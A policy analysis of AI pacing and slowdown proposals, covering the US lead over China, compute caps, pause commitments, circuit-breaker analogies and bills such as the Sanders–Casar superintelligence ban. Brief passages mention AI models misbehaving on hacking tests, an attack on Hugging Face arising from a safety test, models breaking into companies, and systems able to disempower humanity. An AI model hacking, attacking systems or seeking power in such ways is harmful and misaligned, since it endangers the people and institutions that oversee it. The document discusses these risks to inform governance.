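The Institute for Progress's figures allow a rough estimate of how much a cap would shrink the American lead. If a 16-fold compute advantage is worth 13 months, each of its four doublings is worth about 3.3 months. Larsen and Dean's proposed cap, which would cut capability research from 66% of a company's compute to 15%, would give up about two doublings. The remaining advantage would eventually be worth about six months. If China still closed half of that gap by following American laboratories, the lead would be about three months, though Chinese laboratories would also have fewer new American models to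 learn from.

Ordinary safety rules would reduce America's lead over China far less than a compute cap would. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that they would add 1–2% to the cost of training, which would reduce a tenfold compute advantage to about 9.8-fold. At 3.3 months per doubling, that is a loss of about three days. The estimate is a good answer to people who oppose testing requirements because of China, but it can't be used to defend a compute cap.

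In the second scenario, American laboratories keep building but hold new models back for longer before release. If they wait an extra six months, Chinese laboratories lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the true gap probably stays about the same and might widen. The gap couldn't widen indefinitely, because China could still make progress on its own. American companies would lose some revenue, but according to ChinaTalk, that revenue wouldn't necessarily go to Chinese laboratories.

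A release delay adds less protection if companies can already stop rivals from training on their models' outputs, which is called distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that new protections have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. A grey market in China resells access to Claude and sometimes sells users' prompts and Claude's answers. Hiding a model's reasoning still leaves the code it writes visible, and a rival can test that code and use it for training.

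### Why weak security changes the sum

A lead is worth little if the other side can steal the model. Suppose an American company racing at full speed would build a dangerous model in 12 months but would need 18 to make its security strong enough to keep out Chinese spies. China would steal the model soon after the company finished it, and the lead would almost disappear. If the company instead took 20 months, China would have to build its own model. If that took China 24 months, the United States would have a four-month lead.

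AI Futures Project argues for slowing down AI development while improving security as fast as possible. The argument depends on companies improving their security during the slowdown. If they don't, they give up part of their lead and China can still steal their models.

### The case against relying on the lead

An average US lead of seven months across all benchmarks could be a shorter lead in the race to recursive self-improvement. In ChinaTalk's view, Chinese laboratories are closest to the United States in agentic coding, in which a model writes and runs programs on its own. This is also the ability most useful for automating AI research.

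The estimates also vary. In May, a US Commerce Department analysis put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, according to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* (2026). By late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggested the gap might grow to nine months. A slowdown that cut the lead by six months would leave two months of an eight-month lead, but it would put China ahead if the lead were really only four months.

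Chip supply could move the gap in either direction. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports that China gets nearly a quarter of its compute from chips rented abroad and another fifth from smuggled chips. If new American controls cut off both, the 16-fold advantage would grow to about 29-fold, widening the gap by nearly three months. But middlemen may find other countries to rent from, large Chinese companies have stockpiles, and Huawei and others are racing to replace Nvidia's chips. They are still far from doing so. Only a fifth of the advanced memory made by China's CXMT is usable.

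Anthropic argues that tighter controls on chips and distillation could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. It has an obvious interest in restricting its Chinese competitors.

The most serious worry is that the United States couldn't recover a lost lead. AI Futures Project assumes that American companies could speed up again if China came close to overtaking them, but they would have to notice in time and restart quickly. If China already had AI that could do most of its research, it might advance faster than the Americans could at full speed, and a Chinese lead of a few weeks could grow into one they never closed. Nobody knows whether automated research would work this way, but the possibility is a good reason to end such a slowdown well before the American lead runs out. The usable time is therefore shorter than the year the forecasters estimate.

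### What the two governments say

The American government opposes slowing down. The White House calls its AI plan "Winning the Race", and Sacks has said that with a lead of six to nine months, "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. President Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal and said that "whoever wins AI wins". Members of both parties in Congress also fear losing to China, as quotations from Ted Cruz and Chuck Schumer in Lawfare show.

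The administration accepts some cooperation with China. In May the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would set up a protocol on AI safety, but that this was possible only because the United States was ahead. In September the White House took steps towards a hotline for reporting incidents, which could help in an emergency but wouldn't slow AI development in either country.

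Chinese state media have been hostile to Amodei's idea. The *Global Times* called it an attempt to curb China's development and preserve American dominance. *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, cites Chinese experts who say that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate want to contain China. Media commentary isn't official policy, and Beijing could take a different position in a negotiation.

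In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead the US would need before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Amodei writes that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. Qian expects "get ahead first" to become a permanent argument against regulating speed, because people can always point to some other Chinese advantage. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity can't replace the advanced chips China lacks.

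If Qian is right, waiting for a comfortable lead means never slowing down. The government could avoid this by saying in advance how large a lead it needs and how it will measure that lead.

### What an international limit would add and require

A limit that also bound China could last much longer. The AI Futures Project thinks an agreement could gain years, perhaps decades, rather than the year or so it expects from domestic limits. Governments would then have time to try difficult rules, such as risk ceilings, and correct them. They could also choose a target for the whole frontier, whereas a country acting alone has to guess what its rivals will do.

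The forecasters would still start with domestic limits if necessary. China might decide to regulate for its own safety, and American officials would gain experience they could use in a later agreement. The US government could impose domestic limits without any other country's agreement, though some would need Congress.

An international limit would require much more:

- The United States and China would have to agree on auditors, and preferably bring in other countries.
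- Each side would have to reveal more than a company reveals to its own government.
- The parties would have to find or restrict chips outside the agreement, which a country could use in secret.
- They would need a plan for the compute that piled up.

AI Futures Project thinks countries that prepared for a limit might be able to avoid a temporary shutdown of most of their chips by modifying data centres so that the chips could run existing models but not train new ones.

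China would also need a reason to sign. A limit that slows both countries equally preserves the American lead, just as a proportional limit on companies protects the market leader. Export controls give the United States more room to slow down alone, but they make China harder to persuade because they support its suspicion that slowing down is a form of containment. One possible concession is AI Futures Project's proposal that both countries publish all their AI research under an agreement. This would make cheating easier to detect and give China access to American methods, so the United States would have to accept a smaller lead in exchange for a longer slowdown.

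## Standing rules or case-by-case decisions

A limit that suits this year's models may be too loose or too strict for next year's. Someone can decide case by case whether to change it, or legislators can settle most of the question in advance with a standing rule. The rule states what to measure and how the limit depends on the result, so the limit tightens or loosens without a new vote. Such a limit is endogenous, in the economist's sense that the system being studied determines it.

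A fixed limit, by contrast, stays the same until somebody amends it. Keep the Future Human describes one way the United States could introduce a fixed cap of 10^27 FLOP on training, starting with a pause on national security grounds. A president could also issue an emergency order after deciding that the danger has arrived. And a company can slow itself down, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026.

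*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) describes pacing as going faster when people are comfortable with security and resilience, and slowing down when more speed would overwhelm institutions. A standing rule would turn that description into a formula. Leicht complains that nobody has agreed on a formula, so opponents can attack plans that supporters don't have, and supporters can promise benefits that no actual mechanism would deliver.

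### A rule changes what it measures

An endogenous limit responds to AI progress and also affects it. Suppose the best score on a capability index rises by 30 points a year when companies use 60% of their compute for capability research, and that progress is proportional to the square root of that share. A law sets next year's share at 60% minus 3 percentage points for every point the score rose this year. After a year at 60%, the formula gives a negative number, so all capability research stops. The score then doesn't rise, so the law allows 60% again the following year.

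The limit would swing between a full stop and full speed forever, although a steady value exists at 15%. With that share, the score rises by 15 points a year and the formula gives 15% again. A regulator could reach 15% by moving the share only a quarter of the way towards the formula's result at each review. After six reviews, the share would be within a percentage point.

Developers also change their behaviour on purpose. Westover (2026) points out in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that if regulators stop only dangerous deployments, companies have less reason to release models or to run them on tasks where they might misbehave, such as hacking tests. Regulators would then see fewer bad results, and the public would know less about what the best models can do.

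The same feedback can help. A company has a good reason to build its safeguards early if it expects to stop at some level of capability without them. This only works if the company believes it will really have to stop.

### A promise that nobody wants to keep

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained why such a threat may not be believable. In one of their examples, a government doesn't want houses built on a flood plain, so it says it won't pay for flood defences there. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But they know that once the houses exist, the defences will be worth their cost and the government will pay for them, so they build on the flood plain. Economists call this time inconsistency, because the best plan in advance is no longer the best when the time comes to carry it out.

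A pause in AI development can have the same problem. Suppose a model that crosses a dangerous line without safeguards causes an expected harm of 10, in invented units. The developer can prepare safeguards in advance, which costs it 3 and reduces the expected harm to 2. If it hasn't prepared, a year-long pause gives it time to do so and also reduces the harm to 2, but costs the country 12.

When an unprepared model crosses the line, the officials in office at the time compare a total of 14 with the pause (12 + 2) to 10 without it, so they waive the pause. The developer expected the waiver and didn't prepare, so the country bears the full harm of 10.

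Now suppose the pause is automatic. The developer prepares, because a lost year would cost it far more than 3. The total cost is then 5. Preparation might still fail one time in ten, which would force the country to pause, at a total cost of 17. The expected cost is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 17 = 6.2, well below 10. Committing to the pause in advance is therefore worthwhile, even though carrying it out looks like a mistake each time.

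Real officials would have another reason to give in, since the drawbacks of a pause come during their term and the benefits may come after it. A law can't remove that temptation entirely, because Congress can repeal it and a president can decline to enforce it. But a law is harder to undo than a company's own policy, which the company can rewrite in a meeting, because repeal takes a public vote in both houses.

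### What companies did with their own promises

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. It dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Kydland and Prescott would have predicted something close to this, because the promise was easy to make in 2023, when the dangerous models were still some way off, but had become hard to keep by the time it might have applied.

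OpenAI wrote an exception to its own limit in advance, as Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*. The exception lets OpenAI match a less careful rival, so its limit is in a sense endogenous too, but it loosens just when the danger is probably rising.

A company may also make one set of commitments to the government and have another of its own. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for California's SB 53 that is separate from its own scaling policy. The state can penalise Anthropic only for breaking the compliance framework.

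AI companies do sometimes stop voluntarily. OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer of 2026, and every pause that year was voluntary, since no law required one. Sanders's office therefore went too far in September when it said that AI companies had promised to halt if their technology outran their safeguards, but that none had taken meaningful steps to back this up, as MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports. Still, the rewritten pledges are a reason to doubt that companies will stop when stopping would mean losing their lead.

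### Other reasons to decide in advance

Congress can take years to act. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that AI could go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in that time. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold while a bill spends two years in Congress. Congress has to act only once to create a standing rule, but passing that rule takes as long as passing any other law.

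An emergency order is faster than either. But it depends on the president being willing to issue it, and Donald Trump told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. A president who changed his mind after a disaster would have to write the order in days. Leicht expects policymakers to adopt a flawed version of pacing if nobody has worked out a good one beforehand.

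Rules also let companies plan. A developer that knows it will need stronger security at a certain capability level can hire the engineers a year ahead, and its investors can estimate the cost. But a limit that changes with a measurement is less predictable than a fixed one, because companies have to forecast the measurement as well as read the law. This is one reason to use simple formulas that change slowly.

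It is easier to treat companies alike under a standing rule than through case-by-case decisions. Westover expects safety cases to be complicated and the standards for judging them unprincipled, which would let auditors favour a company for reasons unrelated to safety. In his June essay, Amodei asks for protection against political favouritism whenever the government blocks a model. But even a uniform rule affects companies unequally, because the leading company reaches any capability threshold first and its rivals can catch up while it waits.

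The last attraction of standing rules is that, like if-then commitments, they should impose little burden if the danger never appears, as long as they measure danger reasonably well. A rule that measures general ability instead may restrict a company whose models are powerful but harmless.

### When the measurement is wrong

In 2019, when Dario Amodei was its research director, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared fake news, impersonation and spam. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) recalls this episode and argues that each stronger model can't become an automatic excuse for more government control. A standing rule written in 2019 might well have set its limit near GPT-2, and if nobody had raised that limit, the rule would have stopped the whole industry at a model that now looks primitive.

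The example is a good reason not to make a threshold permanent, but it does little to justify having none. A mistaken warning about one model is little evidence about the next, and by 2026 models were breaking into real companies. False alarms are a reason to make the automatic response mild, especially if two in three alarms are false, as in the earlier example.

Amodei has argued against writing rules too early. He wrote in June that legislation drafted in 2023 or 2024 would probably have created pointless paperwork and missed the most important risks, so Anthropic supported transparency laws instead. In the same essay, he called for the government to be able to block the deployment of models that posed unacceptable risks in four areas. By November he wanted it to be able to block training and internal use too, so a law passed in June on his terms would have fallen short of what he wanted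 five months later.

Numerical thresholds go out of date even faster than categories. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, complains that draft legislation from Anthropic defined frontier models as those trained on more than 10^25 FLOP, when the actual frontier is around 10^27. A threshold at 1% of the frontier could catch many firms that pose little danger. Anthropic's June framework used the same number, but only for developers that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The framework also called for reviewing the criteria at least once a year and eventually basing them on capability instead of compute.

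Deciding case by case doesn't avoid the measurement problem. Westover mainly criticizes a system in which a company must persuade outside auditors that its model is safe, and stop if it can't. Nobody knows how to make that case convincingly for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would therefore have to rely on judgement while under heavy pressure to say yes, and a company could carry on as before "with a stamp of approval". The system could also hold companies back for too long.

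Lifland agrees that nobody can avoid contested judgements, but still wants the government to have the power to block models, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own profits. Westover would start with limits that require no estimate of risk. Options include banning AI research with any model made in the last six months, or with any made after January 2026, or capping research compute at 10% of the total at the end of 2026, or even at zero. Ideally, a competent organisation would continuously decide how much of each kind of research was wise. Westover doesn't think people could agree on that or write it into law, and would use crude limits until the science of risk assessment improves.

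### Gaming, entrenchment and surprises

People may follow the wording of any written rule without serving its purpose. *Keep the Future Human* closes one loophole by counting the compute of the larger model when a developer uses its outputs to train a smaller one. But it doesn't count training runs that people discard using their own judgement. A developer could train ten models at the limit, keep the best and report a tenth of the compute it used.

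Thezvi doesn't know how anyone could specify a risk assessment that xAI or Meta would find difficult to game. The best remedy is probably to let an inspector treat deliberate evasion as a violation even when it satisfies the wording of the rule. The inspector also needs to be able to threaten a serious penalty. *Okay, But *Who* Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) discusses Amodei's comparison with bank supervision and argues that such supervision works because the government can punish the banks.

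A standing rule can also entrench the people who wrote it. Hot Air argues that the auditors in Amodei's plan all come from a movement tied to Anthropic, though it supports this mostly with insinuations about their private lives. The Blaze makes the more familiar argument that rules favour large companies. Both objections apply at least as strongly to case-by-case decisions, because a well-connected company can lobby over every model instead of once over the law. But a bad rule lasts longer than a bad decision, which is a reason to make legislators reconsider it.

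Judgement matters most when something happens that nobody planned for, as when a safety test led to the attack on Hugging Face. Legislators can allow for surprises without leaving the whole limit to an agency's discretion. They can let the agency add restrictions quickly but require it to publish its reasons and set an end date before it waives one.

### What stock markets show about lines

A stock exchange's circuit breaker is a hard tripwire with a long record. When an index falls by a set percentage, the exchange automatically stops trading to give investors time to think. China introduced one at the start of January 2016. A 5% move in an index of large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day.

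On 4 January, the first day of trading under the rule, the index hit both limits. On 7 January it did so again, and the market closed within half an hour of opening. After the first halt, investors knew that a further fall of two percentage points would leave them unable to sell until the next day, and many therefore sold immediately. The regulator suspended the system that evening, after four days of trading.

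Avanidhar Subrahmanyam warned in a 1994 paper that traders who expect a halt may bring their trades forward, which makes prices swing more and the halt more likely. Researchers call this the magnet effect. A 2003 study by Cho, Russell and colleagues found evidence of it in Taiwan, where share prices sped up as they approached their upper daily limit, though the evidence was weak for the lower limit. A 2007 study by Abad and Pascual found no such effect in Spain, where hitting a limit led to an auction of about five minutes. Investors seem to have less reason to rush when the interruption is brief.

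The spacing of the thresholds also matters. American stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes after a 7% fall and again after 13%, and close for the day at 20%. In March 2020 the market reached the first threshold four times but never the second.

An AI developer might rush in a similar way. Suppose Congress passed a law in October 2026 that banned new pretraining runs above a certain size from 1 January 2027, but let existing ones finish. A company planning to start in March would try to start in December instead, and might skip two months of security work to do so. Under such a law, Anthropic would have lost its run by delaying pretraining until January, so the law would have penalized the caution it was meant to encourage.

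The obvious fix is to cover runs already under way, and another is to choose a cut-off date in the past. Nobody can rush to beat Westover's possible cut-off of January 2026, because it had passed before anyone proposed it. A short first response, like the Spanish auction, would also reduce the gain from rushing.

The analogy with stock-market circuit breakers is much weaker as evidence about whether a pause in AI development would work. Share prices are public and change by the second, while capability tests take weeks and their results may stay inside the company. An exchange halts everyone who trades there, but an American pause would leave Chinese laboratories free to continue. Markets can also reopen after a fixed time because the halt only has to give people time to think, whereas a dangerous model stays dangerous until somebody improves the safeguards.

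### Combining rules with judgement

Congress could write the trigger and the response into law and let an agency set the threshold. The law might require developers to have approved security before further training any model that scores above the threshold. Experts at the agency could then update the number without a new vote. But an agency under pressure could raise the threshold whenever a popular model came close, which would bring back the problem the law was supposed to solve. It would help to let the agency tighten the threshold immediately but make it wait six months before a looser one took effect, so that it couldn't use the change to exempt a model that had already reached the threshold.

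Another design starts the limit automatically and lets people decide how long it lasts. Suppose crossing a line stops further training for two months, after which an agency may extend the stop by six months. If 32% of alarms are real and the agency extends the stop only for those, the average stop lasts 0.32 × 8 + 0.68 × 2, or about 3.9 months. A rule that imposed eight months every time would stop training for about twice as long on average. Officials still use their judgement, but only after the stop has begun, when they can't avoid a decision by delaying it.

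The law also has to say what happens if the agency misses its deadline. If the limit lapses, an overworked agency could lift it on a dangerous model by accident. If the limit continues, the developer has a strong reason to hand over evidence quickly, but a hostile agency could hold the developer back by doing nothing. Continuing the limit seems safer, provided the developer can ask a court to order a decision.

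An expiry date on the whole law would address entrenched power and outdated measures, because Congress would have to review it. But it would also weaken the commitment, since a company two months before the law expires has more reason to wait than to invest in compliance, and chips and training data would accumulate in the meantime. Putting the date on the thresholds instead would avoid most of this problem. The agency would have to defend or revise each threshold every year, and the old one would stay in force until the agency replaced it.

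### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's November 2026 outline mixes rules and judgement in much this way. The table shows how each of the five principles divides them.

| Principle | What the law would fix | What people would still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents | Whether an assessment is good enough |
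| Testing and auditing | Agencies or licensed organisations test every frontier model | Whether a risk is unacceptable, in which case the government may block the model |
| Embedded evaluators | Every frontier company gives outside examiners roughly an employee's access | Whether the company's safety practices are adequate |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | A new model waits, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before it helps improve its successors | How much longer the wait should be, and which models and projects to exempt |
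| Pacing the frontier | Models above a capability threshold need matching safety and security | Where the thresholds lie and what each requires |

Only the waiting period is specified as a number. An agency could start enforcing it soon after the law passed, but would have to hire staff and agree on tests before enforcing the thresholds. Amodei suggests that a body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, could set the thresholds. According to Hot Air, he would have that body block models that are too capable for their safeguards, even those that pose no imminent danger.

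Westover and Lifland think Amodei is wrong to prefer capability thresholds to a cap on research compute. A threshold lets companies go at full speed until they reach it, which Westover compares to braking only near the edge of a cliff, when the brakes may work less well than the driver expected. A company's promise to stop later is also hard to believe, and China has little reason to negotiate based on such a promise. Slowing down now is more convincing because it requires a sacrifice.

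Amodei would let states set stricter rules, which would give some protection against a badly drafted federal law because a state could act on a danger that Congress had missed.

Anthropic's lobbying has been less ambitious than Amodei's proposals. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI says the company's lobbyists have promoted only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. According to Common Dreams, the draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if the model posed imminent catastrophic harm. UA.News reports that one of Anthropic's top lobbyists later promised to revise it. Bullock says an easy test would be to write the strong bill Amodei describes and see whether Anthropic supports it in public.

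OpenAI's statement of the same day also describes a standing rule, with thresholds that rise as safeguards improve, but nobody is currently required to follow it. UA.News points out that the statement doesn't explain what role the government would play or what would happen to a company that broke the limits.

### A ban, or no limit at all

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026, would combine standing rules with case-by-case decisions. It would ban superintelligence permanently. A pause on other advanced AI development would begin automatically and last until a new federal agency was running and had written its rules. The agency would then decide case by case which advanced systems companies could deploy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*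 (2026).

The end of the pause depends on the agency's progress, which is a poor measure of the danger. Congress could prolong the pause for years by refusing to fund the agency, and a compliant agency could end it quickly by issuing weak rules.

The ban's scope also depends heavily on how it defines superintelligence. The summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The version that Common Dreams quotes from the unveiling covers systems that exceed human performance in most domains. The first wording would probably ban a model that equals people in 60 fields out of 100 and beats them in the other 40, but the second wouldn't. Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity, regardless of its other abilities.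 Including systems that are easy to modify is sensible, given the elicitation gap.

Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face dissolution. Companies may doubt that a government would dissolve them, for the reason Kydland and Prescott gave. Anthropic went public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Hot Air, and a government might not want to destroy that much of its citizens' savings. If Anthropic thought there was a 1% chance that the government would dissolve it, the expected loss would be $15 billion, less than a $20 billion fine it was sure to pay.

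Proposals at the other end of the range set no limit on pace. *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025) sets out the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz's position in nine pillars, which include punishing harmful uses and protecting against catastrophic cyber risks. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* would require developers to publish how they handle safety, leave accountability mostly to existing liability law, and bar states from passing several kinds of AI law for three years. That bar is itself a standing rule, but it restrains legislators instead of developers. At the current pace, the length of the tasks that models can complete would grow about 500-fold over those three years.

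Liability is decided entirely case by case, since a court considers each harm after it has happened. This works well for fraud and faulty products, where courts can compensate victims and the threat of damages makes companies careful. It works badly for a harm so large that no company could pay for it, or that leaves nobody to sue.

Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December. Democrats take control of Congress from the Republicans in January 2027 (Actualno, *Страх от загуба на контрол*, 2026), and Casar wants the ban to be one of the new majority's priorities. The bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.
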